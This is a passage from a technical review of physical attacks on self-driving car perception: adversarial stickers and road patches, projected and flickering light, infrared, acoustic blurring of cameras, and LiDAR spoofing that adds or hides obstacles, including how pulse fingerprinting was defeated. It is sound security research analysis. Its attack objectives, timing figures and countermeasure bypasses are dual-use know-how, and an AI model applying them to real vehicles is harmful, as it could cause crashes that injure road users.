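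Labelling a small share of weather data can make the rest much more useful. Tang and colleagues trained a detector on real snow data from CADC with labels on one frame in ten, and it scored 67.4 on cars. They then used that detector to label the remaining frames automatically and trained a new detector on the result. The new detector scored 70.8, slightly above the 70.2 of one trained on human labels for every frame.

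## How patterns, projected light and sound mislead cameras

An attacker, unlike the weather, can tailor a disturbance to one particular network. Doing so is an optimisation problem:

maximise J(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, δ the change to it, f the network and y the correct answer. J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, but the attacker adjusts only the image, to raise the loss.

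With white-box access, the attacker can calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and how steeply. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recalculate the gradient and repeat. In a black-box attack, they have to estimate that direction by comparing the network's outputs for many trial images, or compute the pattern on another network and hope it also fools the target.

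Tiny changes to an image can add up because it contains so many numbers. A picture of a sign 100 pixels wide and 100 tall has 30,000 brightness values, counting red, green and blue separately. Suppose the network's raw score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of about 0.01. Changing every value by 1% of the brightness range, each in the harmful direction, lowers the raw score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 30,000 = 3, which reduces the confidence from 0.95 to about 0.49. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically moves the raw score by only 0.02. The same effect helps explain why a real detector, though not a simple sum, can cope with sensor noise and still fail on a crafted pattern.

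### Making one pattern work from many viewpoints

Such a faint pattern would rarely work on a real sign. The camera might not record it, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker cannot control the background. A pattern computed for one photograph can also easily fail on the next, because the sign grows in the image as the car approaches, and the angle and light change.

The usual solution is expectation over transformations, which means optimising one pattern for its average effect over many views of the object. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a version of it against road-sign classifiers, networks that name the sign in a cropped image. Their objective was:

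minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

E is the average over the views xᵢ, and Tᵢ rotates, shrinks or skews the pattern to match each view. The team wanted a specific wrong answer y*, such as a speed limit, so they minimised the loss relative to y* instead of maximising it relative to the truth. The mask M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. P penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and λ sets how strongly the optimisation favours a small, inconspicuous change.

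Software can generate the views by rotating and resizing an image. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives an example with rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original. These sizes cover a fivefold change in distance, such as from 50 metres to 10. Eykholt's team added photographs of real signs because generated views can miss physical effects.

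A pattern may have a low average loss across views even if it fails in one view out of ten. Whether that one view is enough for the car to avoid the error depends on how its software combines successive images.

### Stickers on signs and patches on roads

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres, and the classifier gave the wrong answer every time. They then drove towards the sign from about 75 metres away, at up to 32 kilometres per hour, and checked every tenth video frame. The stickers worked in 84.8% of those frames. A printed poster covering the whole sign worked in all of them, while stickers that imitated graffiti worked from only two-thirds of the fixed positions.

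These conditions favoured the attack. The team had white-box access to a network it had built itself, which distinguished only 17 types of sign. They also cropped each image by hand, so the network didn't have to find the sign. When the crops were partly random, the stickers produced the intended wrong answer less often, about 70% of the time. Some successes were also narrow. From one position, the network scored "speed limit 45" at 0.37 and "stop" at 0.31.

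*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that the same stickers did not fool the detectors of the time, which must locate a sign as well as identify it. Eykholt's group soon adapted its method to a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* moved the pattern from the sign to the camera lens, where a single dotted sticker can affect the whole scene, but the attacker needs access to the car to apply it.

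Lane centring is a driver-assistance feature that detects the lane lines and steers the car between them. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering angle can change, so even a complete error in one frame moves a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. An attacker therefore has to mislead the system over many frames in a row. Each error also turns the car slightly, which changes the camera's next view of the road.

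The team therefore simulated the car's movement while optimising the pattern, a greyscale design that looks like dirt on a road repair. They inserted it digitally into 40 recordings of real drives and tested one attack to the left and one to the right in each, for 80 scenarios in total. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, the team's figure for an average driver's reaction time. At least 97.5% succeeded, in 0.9 seconds on average. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would take over driving when they saw even the most visible version of the patch.

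The simulated movement made a large difference. The team compared its patch with one optimised from a single frame using expectation over transformations, and with a plain white line painted across the same area.

| Length of altered road | Patch with simulated movement | Patch optimised from one frame | Painted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
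| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The patch had to be as long as three buses and wide enough to fill the lane to get the best results. The evidence that it would work on a real road is also indirect. Sato and colleagues printed a 1:12 model of a road with a patch on it and viewed it through OpenPilot's own camera. OpenPilot produced steering commands of 20 to 24 degrees under 12 levels of light, compared with about 1 degree without the patch. In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.

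In a test with a real Toyota Camry, the team fed false lane positions from the simulation directly into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all 10 runs at 45 kilometres per hour. Its automatic emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in 5 runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The car therefore had little protection once lane detection had failed, but the team did not test whether a physical patch on a road would cause that failure. When the team tried patches made for one version of OpenPilot's lane network on other versions, 63% worked on average.

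### Projected pictures, flickering lamps and infrared

Some attacks with light need no optimisation. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on face recognition, summarises work in which Nassi and colleagues projected pictures of pedestrians and road signs onto the surroundings of cars with driver assistance, and the cars responded as if the pictures were real. A picture shown for 0.42 seconds was enough to fool a Tesla, and 0.125 seconds was enough for a system from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021). The pictures made the systems stop or report the wrong speed limit. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about four frames in 0.125 seconds, so a tracker that confirms an object after three detections would accept the picture as real.

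*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which projected false lane lines onto a test track, contrasts projection with crafted patterns. A crafted pattern exploits a flaw in the network, whereas the network is right to recognise a projected pedestrian's shape. The system mistakes the flat image for a real person because a single camera does not measure depth. A LiDAR would detect only the road surface there, though some attacks target both sensors at once.

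Other attacks shine light into the camera. *GhostImage* used lens flare, the stray reflections that appear when a bright source faces a lens, to place optimised patterns in the image. Success rates against image classifiers reached 100% at some distances between projector and camera.

Flickering light can make a camera record a pattern that people cannot see. Most car cameras record an image line by line, from top to bottom. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a camera that starts each line 30 microseconds after the one above it, so a sign 100 lines tall takes 3 milliseconds to record. If a lamp pointed at the sign changes colour during that time, the camera records coloured stripes. People do not notice flicker above roughly 50 to 90 cycles per second, so the sign looks normally lit to them.

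The stripes drift from frame to frame unless the flicker matches the camera's frame rate. They also have to cover a sign that grows in the image as the car approaches. The team tracked the car and adjusted the light as it moved. They tested two versions outdoors in daylight, on a real car with a camera used in Baidu's Apollo driving platform. The tests covered distances of 10 to 32 metres from a stop sign, mostly at about 10 kilometres per hour.

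The simpler version of the attack needed no access to the car. On average, the sign classifier was wrong in 81.5% of frames when the attackers knew its internals and in 73.4% when they did not, but the wrong answer kept changing, and the most common one appeared in only about half of the frames. The other version made the classifier give a wrong answer the attackers had chosen in about 83% of frames, but it needed a sensor attached to the victim's car. The paper's headline rates of 94% and 97% come from the best runs.

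Speeds of up to 30 kilometres per hour had no clear effect on the attack, but distance and the shape of the sign did. The classifier gave the chosen answer in 47% of frames at the distance where the camera first saw the whole sign, compared with more than 80% within 25 metres. In stationary tests without knowledge of the network, the simpler version of the attack never changed the answer for a triangular yield sign. Guo and colleagues trained the classifier themselves, so the results do not show how a commercial one would respond.

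Long exposures blur the stripes because each line collects light through several colour changes. In a scale-model test, the attack never produced the chosen answer at an exposure of 1/250 of a second. The team argues that cars normally use exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur, although cameras often need longer ones in the dark.

People cannot see infrared light, even when it is steady. Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light unless a filter blocks it, and some driver-assistance systems use infrared-sensitive cameras for night vision. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average attack success rates above 90% for almost all the camera positions tested around an illuminated sign. The success rate fell in some positions where the sign reflected the infrared source into the camera. The tests also included a car approaching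 from 30 metres at 10 and 30 kilometres per hour, but the 90% figure comes from fixed positions.

Earlier attacks bounced infrared laser light off signs. According to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), these attacks often needed powerful lasers and could show only a fixed pattern. The paper describes a spinning infrared display that can change its pattern or switch on for a particular car. Unlike stickers, the display leaves no changes on the sign for an inspector to find later.

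### Sound that blurs the image

Many cameras have an image stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement with motion sensors and shifts the lens or the picture to compensate. Each sensor contains a small mass on springs. Sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate, so the sensor registers movement even though the camera is still. The stabiliser then compensates for this false movement and blurs the image.

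*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows how much blur this creates. A false acceleration a during an exposure of length T smears an object at distance u by L = F·a·T²/(2u), where F is the focal length of the lens. Doubling the exposure therefore makes the smear four times as long, and nearby objects smear more than distant ones. A false rotation blurs near and distant objects equally. Longer exposures strengthen this attack but weaken the flickering-light attack, so a camera cannot avoid both by changing its exposure.

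The team searched for harmful blurs without access to the networks' internals. In simulation, they hid every object they tried from five detectors, including Apollo's. They then mounted a smartphone in a car, with a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from the phone, and drove through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour. They later ran a standard detector on 1,800 recorded images. The attack hid the target in 98.3% of images, created an object in 43.7% and changed an object's class in 43.1%.

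Hiding an object is the easiest of the three because almost any strong blur removes information, as fog does. Creating an object requires a smear that resembles one, and the results ranged from 17% for a truck on a city street to 76% for a bus at a crossroads. The 1,800 images came from only 12 five-second videos, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 1,800 independent trials. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a moving vehicle, but it doesn't show that a roadside loudspeaker could disturb a car's own camera.

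*TPatch* (2024) combines sound with a printed patch. The patch is designed to be harmless until sound blurs the camera's image in a particular way, which would let an attacker choose when it takes effect.

Ji's team used ultrasound, which fades quickly in air. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, tried audible sound, which can travel further. They used a webcam and YOLO11, a more recent detector. The webcam had no stabiliser, but its light autofocus lens probably vibrates by itself. The detection rate dropped by nearly 10% in two narrow ranges of pitch.

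That is a small effect for an experiment that strongly favoured the attacker. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues fixed the webcam directly to the loudspeaker and filmed photographs on a monitor, so their claim about longer range remains untested. They also defined the detection rate as the share of detections that scored at least 0.5, so an object that the detector missed completely would not count as a failure.

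### Tests on commercial cars

Most of these attacks targeted networks that the researchers had downloaded or trained. An early exception was *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The most thorough test since then, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), suggests that such results do not generalise. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, without knowing how their software worked.

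The team chose the three published attacks with the best evidence of transfer to unknown networks: RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, from a 2019 paper; and FTE, from a 2022 paper. All three use stickers to stop a network from detecting a sign. The team computed each sticker pattern on two public detectors and tested stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The team drove towards the sign three times for each combination, on the roof of a car park in sunshine, starting about 50 metres away and travelling at 8 kilometres per hour. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

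Two of the 30 combinations, one using RP2 and the other SIB, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. That car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on unknown networks. FTE failed on every car, although its paper had reported success against a commercial one.

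Each combination was run only three times, so a pattern that works half the time would still score 0% in one case out of eight. But all 84 runs across the 28 combinations failed, which would be very unlikely if the typical success rate were 50%. The team reproduced the attacks because the original code was not public, and its versions performed about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks the attacks were designed for.

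Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains part of the gap. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars had stored the sign's type and position and kept both until they passed that position, however long that took.

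This memory changes what an attack has to achieve. To hide a sign, the attack must work at every moment when the car could recognise and store it. To make a false sign appear, it needs to work only once. The team expresses this in two formulas:

hiding rate = ∏ hᵢ^(d/nvt)

appearing rate = 1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢ)^(d/nvt)

The formulas divide the distance d at which the car can normally detect the sign into n segments. In segment i, the attack hides the sign in a fraction hᵢ of frames, or creates a false one in a fraction aᵢ. A car that travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign has d/(vt) chances to do so during the approach. If an attack works half the time at every distance and the car has five chances, the formulas give a probability of 3% for hiding a sign and 97% for creating one.

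The next table applies the hiding formula to measurements of printed stop signs at up to 30 metres, for speeds of 40 to 56 kilometres per hour. "Known network" means the network the attackers designed the pattern for. The figures for other networks are averages over six networks.

| Attack | Known network, share of frames | Known network, whole approach | Other networks, share of frames | Other networks, whole approach |
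|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Against a network the attacker knew, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers earlier detections would probably register the sign at that closer range, so this one gap could defeat the attack.

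The formulas treat the chances as independent, but successive frames are not, so the true hiding rates may be higher. The slow test speed also gave the cars more chances to detect each sign. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to store it. At 8 kilometres per hour it has 18 chances, and an attack that works 80% of the time hides the sign on only 2% of approaches. At 48 kilometres per hour it has three chances, and the same attack succeeds on 51%. Attacks that failed in the car park might therefore succeed at normal speeds.

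Memory cannot be the whole explanation either, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, while the car that two attacks fooled had it. The manufacturers' networks may differ too much from the public ones for most patterns to transfer, as the 2020 survey by Modas and colleagues would suggest.

By the same reasoning, memory makes false signs more dangerous. For the version of SIB that creates a stop sign, the calculated success rate over a whole approach is 87.6% on the known network and 64.2% on others. The team did not test false signs on the four cars, and it measured only what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car braked. Remembering fixed positions works for signs because they don't move, so it would not protect a pedestrian whom an attack hides from the detector.

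### Newer detectors and driving models

The six other networks in Wang's calculations include YOLOv8, released in 2023, and two transformers, DETR and YOLOS. Transformers compare all parts of an image with one another, whereas older detectors combine information from small neighbouring areas. The attacks hid the sign in an average of 39% of frames across the six networks, so they still had some effect on networks the attackers had not used. After allowing for memory, the average was about 13%.

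*PHANTOM* (2025) manipulates geometry instead of fine texture, using images stretched to look correct from one position on the road, like a pavement drawing that seems to have depth. In the driving simulator CARLA, at 32 to 80 kilometres per hour, the attack succeeded every time within its range of 7 to 8 metres in sunny and cloudy conditions. In the evening and at night, it succeeded in 50% to 100% of attempts within 4 to 7 metres.

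At that range the car has little time to react correctly. Even at 32 kilometres per hour, it needs about 10 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking. At 80 kilometres per hour, it covers 8 metres in 0.36 seconds. A tracker that waits for several detections might ignore such a brief illusion. *PHANTOM* reports that its illusions tolerate changes in light better than textured patches do and transfer well between detectors. The simulator does not reproduce printing errors, worn paint or a real camera's optics, which are among the main reasons physical attacks fail.

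Some driving models turn images directly into a path, so attackers can target the path itself. These include Waymo's EMMA and other models built on vision-language networks, which process images and text together. Sato and colleagues could not optimise OpenPilot's steering directly because they could not trace a gradient back to the image through the software between lane detection and steering, so they bent the detected lane lines instead. In a single network that outputs the path, an attacker with white-box access can trace the gradient from the path to the pixels. A misread sign would matter to such a model only if it changed the path, so the success rates of attacks on sign classifiers do not apply to it.

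## How LiDAR is spoofed to add or remove objects

A LiDAR cannot directly check where a pulse of light came from. After it fires, its receiver stays open for less than a microsecond, and light of the right wavelength that arrives in that time counts as an echo. An attacker can therefore create a false echo by shining a matching laser into the sensor, and the echo's arrival time determines where the false point appears.

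Every 100 nanoseconds of delay puts a point 15 metres further away. If a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, a false pulse that arrives 200 nanoseconds before the real echo puts the point at 10 metres. One that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the echo puts it at 55 metres. The attacker controls only the distance, so a false point always lies on the line the sensor is pointing along at that moment. But the receiver also picks up strong light from somewhat off that line, so one laser beside the road can affect points across many degrees of the scan.

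The false pulse is usually stronger than the real echo. A pedestrian's coat scatters laser light in all directions and returns only a tiny part of it to the sensor, while an attacker's beam goes straight to the sensor and can stay narrow. Many LiDARs report only the strongest echo, so they record the false point instead of the real one. A creation attack arranges the false points in the shape of an object, and a removal attack uses them to replace the points of a real object.

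### From a false pulse to a false object

The simplest attack sends the LiDAR's own pulse back after a delay. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) dates the first such attack to 2015 and notes that it cannot place a phantom object closer to the sensor than the attacker is. If the attacker stands 20 metres away, the LiDAR's pulse takes 67 nanoseconds to reach them. A phantom at 5 metres needs light to arrive back at the sensor 33 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, so the attacker would have to fire before the LiDAR does.

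A synchronised attack relies on predicting when the LiDAR will fire its next pulse. Early spinning LiDARs fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict when the later ones will come.

The false points must then survive processing by the car's software. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how Baidu's Apollo platform processes LiDAR points. Apollo uses a map to delete points that lie off the road. It sorts the rest into an overhead grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises each cell by features such as the number of points and their height and brightness. For each cell, a neural network estimates the probability that it belongs to an obstacle. Apollo drops cells below 0.5, joins the others into candidate objects, discards candidates with low average confidence, draws boxes around the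 rest and passes them to the tracker.

An attacker has to get a phantom through every one of these steps, but can remove a real object from the list by making it fail any one of them. Removal is therefore easier in one respect, because the false points don't have to resemble an object. However, as with road signs, an attack has to work for longer to hide an object than to create one.

### Creating a car from 60 points

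Cao, Zhou and colleagues tried to create a fake obstacle about 5 metres in front of a car. They attacked a Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR with 16 beams, and could reliably place about 60 false points in a strip 8 degrees wide. A real car that close returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees.

The team tried to imitate an obstacle directly by replaying recorded false points, moving them to 100 different angles around the car, and testing 100 random shapes of 160 points each. Apollo detected no obstacle in any of these trials.

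The team then treated the attack as an optimisation problem, as attackers do with stickers on road signs:

minimise L(x ⊕ t′; M)

Here x is the grid of features from a real scan, t′ is the grid from the false points, and ⊕ merges the two, for instance by adding the number of points in each cell. M is Apollo's network, and the loss L is small when the network reports an obstacle where the attacker wants one. The optimisation could only rotate, shift or stretch patterns that the laser had already produced, which kept the solution roughly within what the equipment could produce. Gradient search succeeded in 30% of attempts, because it often stopped at a pattern that no small change could improve. Starting the search from many sampled positions raised the rate to about 75%.

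In this white-box attack, the researchers recorded the false points indoors and merged them into scans Baidu had collected on streets in Sunnyvale, California. They did not fire a laser at a car on the road. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept a car waiting at a red light from setting off again.

A network can detect a car from so few points because it has to recognise cars that are far away or mostly hidden. A car that returns 2,000 points at 5 metres returns only about 56 at 30 metres. An attacker can copy such a sparse pattern and place it just ahead of the vehicle, where a real car would return far more points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presents a black-box creation attack that exploits this weakness with at most 200 false points on the same model of LiDAR. A nearby car should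 return so few points only if something stands in front of it, and some defences look for phantoms that break this rule.

### Removing a real object

The most direct removal attack exploits the filter that discards points below a minimum range. The sensor or the driving software applies this filter because distances very close to a LiDAR are unreliable and the car's own roof can cause reflections. For the VLP-16, the minimum is 90 centimetres in Apollo and 40 in Autoware, an open-source driving system. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) sent false echoes that appeared to come from closer than this minimum. To fall within 90 centimetres, an echo has to arrive no more than 6 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. The LiDAR recorded the strong false echo instead of the real one, and the software then deleted the false point for being too close, leaving no point in that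 direction.

The attack removed points whether the VLP-16 was set to report the strongest echo from each pulse, the last echo, or both.

Indoors, the attack could clear a sector of about 45 degrees, which is 7.7 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres. To find out how much of that sector an attacker needs, the team deleted points from recorded scans of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles between 6 and 28 metres away. Apollo stopped detecting pedestrians when the gap reached 3 degrees and vehicles when it reached 15 degrees. PointPillars, one of the LiDAR detectors in the weather benchmarks, stopped detecting them at 2 and 6 degrees. Autoware, which groups neighbouring points instead of using a neural network for this step, detected them until the gap reached 8 and 23 degrees, when almost no points were left.

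Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues also attacked a LiDAR on a car moving at about 5 kilometres per hour, using a laser placed 5 metres away to hide a traffic cone. The success rate was 92.7% when success meant removing at least 90% of the cone's points, and 83.6% when it meant removing all of them. The result shows that equipment can follow a slowly moving LiDAR, but a car at that speed can stop in about a metre.

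The team ran Apollo in a driving simulator at up to 32 kilometres per hour. A gap of 5 degrees was enough to make the simulated car hit a pedestrian or a stationary vehicle, even when the obstacle was inside the gap for only 40% of the drive. The team assumed in the simulation that the laser removed every point in the gap.

Driving alongside the victim's car makes aiming easier, because the two cars hardly move relative to each other. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes a test of the PLA-LiDAR attack done this way. PLA-LiDAR can inject thousands of points to hide or create objects. In the test, the attackers aimed by hand from no more than 15 metres away.

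### Nine LiDARs, and one that could be drawn on

Nearly all of this early work used the VLP-16, which went on sale in 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine LiDARs from seven manufacturers, including six newer models from 2019 to 2021. Using improved equipment, they found the VLP-16 even more vulnerable than earlier work had shown. They placed more than 6,000 false points across over 80 degrees, enough to draw a complete car or person. Within a scan, points landed about 10 centimetres from their intended distance, and the whole pattern shifted back and forth by about 35 centimetres between scans. An attacker with that much control no longer has to find a flaw in the network, because the false car has as many points as a real one.

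No other LiDAR in the study allowed this. The VLP-32c, a 32-beam model from 2017, fires two lasers at once, so false points came in pairs at the same distance and the attacker could not shape them freely. The newer models all had features that prevent synchronisation. Years of creation attacks had assumed that an attacker can draw a chosen pattern, but this held for only one old product.

Removal proved harder to prevent. The team developed an attack in which the attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR will fire. The attacker sends pulses so rapidly that at least one falls within the receiver's open period after every LiDAR pulse. Each real point moves to a random distance between zero and c/(2f), where c is the speed of light and f is the number of attack pulses per second. Some of these points land outside the range that the software accepts and disappear, and the others scatter along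 the beam. In a test with five real cars parked in front of a stationary LiDAR, a version of PointPillars that Apollo uses failed to detect the cars for more than 10 seconds, or 100 scans in a row.

This attack is closer to jamming than to imitation. Software could detect the resulting noise fairly easily, but recovering the scene it hides is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that the finished point cloud holds almost no information for recovering the scene, and instead tries to rebuild it from the full waveform of returning light.

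### Random timing

Manufacturers introduced certain features to reduce accidental interference between LiDARs, and these features also stop synchronised attacks. When many cars carry LiDARs, one car's pulses can enter another car's sensor and create false points. Varying the time between pulses prevents these points from forming a stable shape.

The same variation prevents an attacker from accurately predicting when the LiDAR will fire. If it fires 10 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker expects, the false point moves by 1.5 metres. Each point moves by a different amount, so the points meant to form a false car scatter along the beams.

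Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured the timing of five LiDARs with this feature and simulated its effect on false cars up to 14 metres ahead. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported any object overlapping the intended position. For five detectors trained on the KITTI dataset, attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with fixed timing, while random timing reduced the average success rates to between 16% and 34%. The simulated shifts are about twice what the formula c·Δt/2 gives for the measured timing, so the weakest randomisation may reduce attacks less than it did in the simulation.

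A detector's training data made a larger difference than its design. The next table shows the results for versions of PointPillars trained on five different datasets.

| Training data | Creation success, fixed timing | Creation success, random timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The Lyft and nuScenes versions could detect a car from as few as 10 points, so they also detected false cars when only scattered spoofed points remained. This sensitivity helped them against removal attacks, because they could still detect a real car from a few surviving points. The Waymo and Apollo versions were more resistant to creation attacks but less resistant to removal attacks. As with the confidence threshold, making a detector less likely to miss real objects also makes it easier to fool with false ones.

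Random timing protects much less against the rapid-fire attack, which doesn't rely on predicting that timing. On the Helios, a LiDAR with random timing, the attack hid objects from the detectors about 35% less often than on the VLP-16, but crashes still occurred in simulation. The team had Apollo drive towards a stationary car at 40 kilometres per hour and began the attack at different distances. The table gives the number of collisions in ten trials.

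| LiDAR | Protection | Attack from 10 m | From 15 m | From 17 m | From 18 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | Paired firing | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Helios | Random timing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attack began at 10 metres, the car had usually detected the obstacle in time to stop. When it began at 18 metres, the car crashed every time unless its LiDAR had pulse fingerprinting.

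### Pulse fingerprinting

A LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting encodes its pulses so that it can recognise their echoes. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the gap between them, and accepts an echo only if the returning pair has the same gap. Manufacturers don't publish the details, so this description is based on the researchers' measurements.

A random stream of attack pulses occasionally contains a pair with the right gap. On the XT32, about 100 spoofed points per scan got through. That is too few to hide a car, because most of the car's real points remain, which explains why there were no crashes in the simulation. But 100 points can be enough to create a false car. When the researchers kept only 100 random points of a false car, the success rate fell by 3% on average. It fell substantially only when they kept 10, and some detectors still detected a car. This test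 assumed that the attacker could choose the shape from which the 100 points came.

A longer code would be harder to match, but it would shorten the sensor's range. Safety rules limit how much laser energy can enter a person's eye in a given time. If a LiDAR sends N pulses per measurement instead of one, each can have only 1/N of the power, and the range falls by a factor of about √N, so four pulses would halve the range. Light at 1,550 nanometres is less harmful to the eye and would allow stronger pulses or more of them.

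The protection did not last. In work presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, reasoned that a LiDAR must accept small errors in the gap, since no measurement is exact. If attack pulses follow one another more closely than this tolerance, some pair will always match. The chance that a false pair passes is then:

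min(1, tolerance / gap between attack pulses)

A laser that fires this fast overheats and becomes too weak to outshine the real echo. The team avoided this by firing only while the LiDAR scanned the target, which let the laser cool for most of each rotation. This requires rough knowledge of the scan but not of the random gap.

The earlier rapid-fire attack had removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted LiDARs, the XT32 and Hesai's AT128. The new version removed 96% and 100% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide, enough to cover a pedestrian or a car at most distances. Outdoors, it hid a real car 12 metres from a stationary XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. The earlier attack had already worked against a third fingerprinted model, the Livox Mid-360.

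### Tests against a car at 60 kilometres per hour

The main difficulty in spoofing a fast-moving car's LiDAR is keeping the beam on the sensor. From 100 metres away, a one-degree error makes the beam miss by 1.7 metres, and a roof-mounted LiDAR is only about 10 centimetres wide. An ordinary camera with a trained detector could not find the sensor even at 10 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues instead tracked the infrared light that every LiDAR must emit, and widened their beam to tolerate small aiming errors.

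The researchers tested the attack on a private road, where a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane and 10 metres from the attack equipment. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the equipment. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour. They used two LiDARs, the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, and the AT128, which has fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian during the attacks at 60 kilometres per hour, and how often it found the pedestrian without an attack.

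| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, found without attack | Horizon, missed under attack | AT128, found without attack | AT128, missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

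The results for the Horizon are strong evidence that the attack works at this speed. Without an attack, the detector almost always found the pedestrian between 10 and 60 metres away. Under attack, it never found the pedestrian beyond 30 metres. At ten scans a second, the sensor makes about six scans as the car moves from 30 to 20 metres away, or 24 over four runs, so the 96% for that stretch probably represents a single detection in 24 scans. Since the car needs about 28 metres to stop, a tracker that waits for several detections would have confirmed the pedestrian too late.

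The AT128 results are convincing only at longer range. At 40 metres and closer, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time or more even without an attack. The attack made no measurable difference between 20 and 30 metres, and in the last 10 metres the detector found the pedestrian more often under attack than without it. This is partly because the spoofing equipment sometimes failed to register the LiDAR's pulses and so did not fire. The detector, a version of PointPillars from Apollo, may also have been poorly suited to this sensor.

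Speed itself had no clear effect on either attack. The Horizon tests also suggest that an attack has to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points before a detector reliably misses the pedestrian, so the 90% threshold behind the 92.7% success rate in *You Can't See Me* was somewhat lenient.

To test adding an object, the team used an older LiDAR with fixed timing, the VLP-32c, and projected a false wall in front of the car. At 60 kilometres per hour, the wall had an average of about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 metres ahead and about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. The team did not measure whether a detector reported the wall in this test.

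### With software in control

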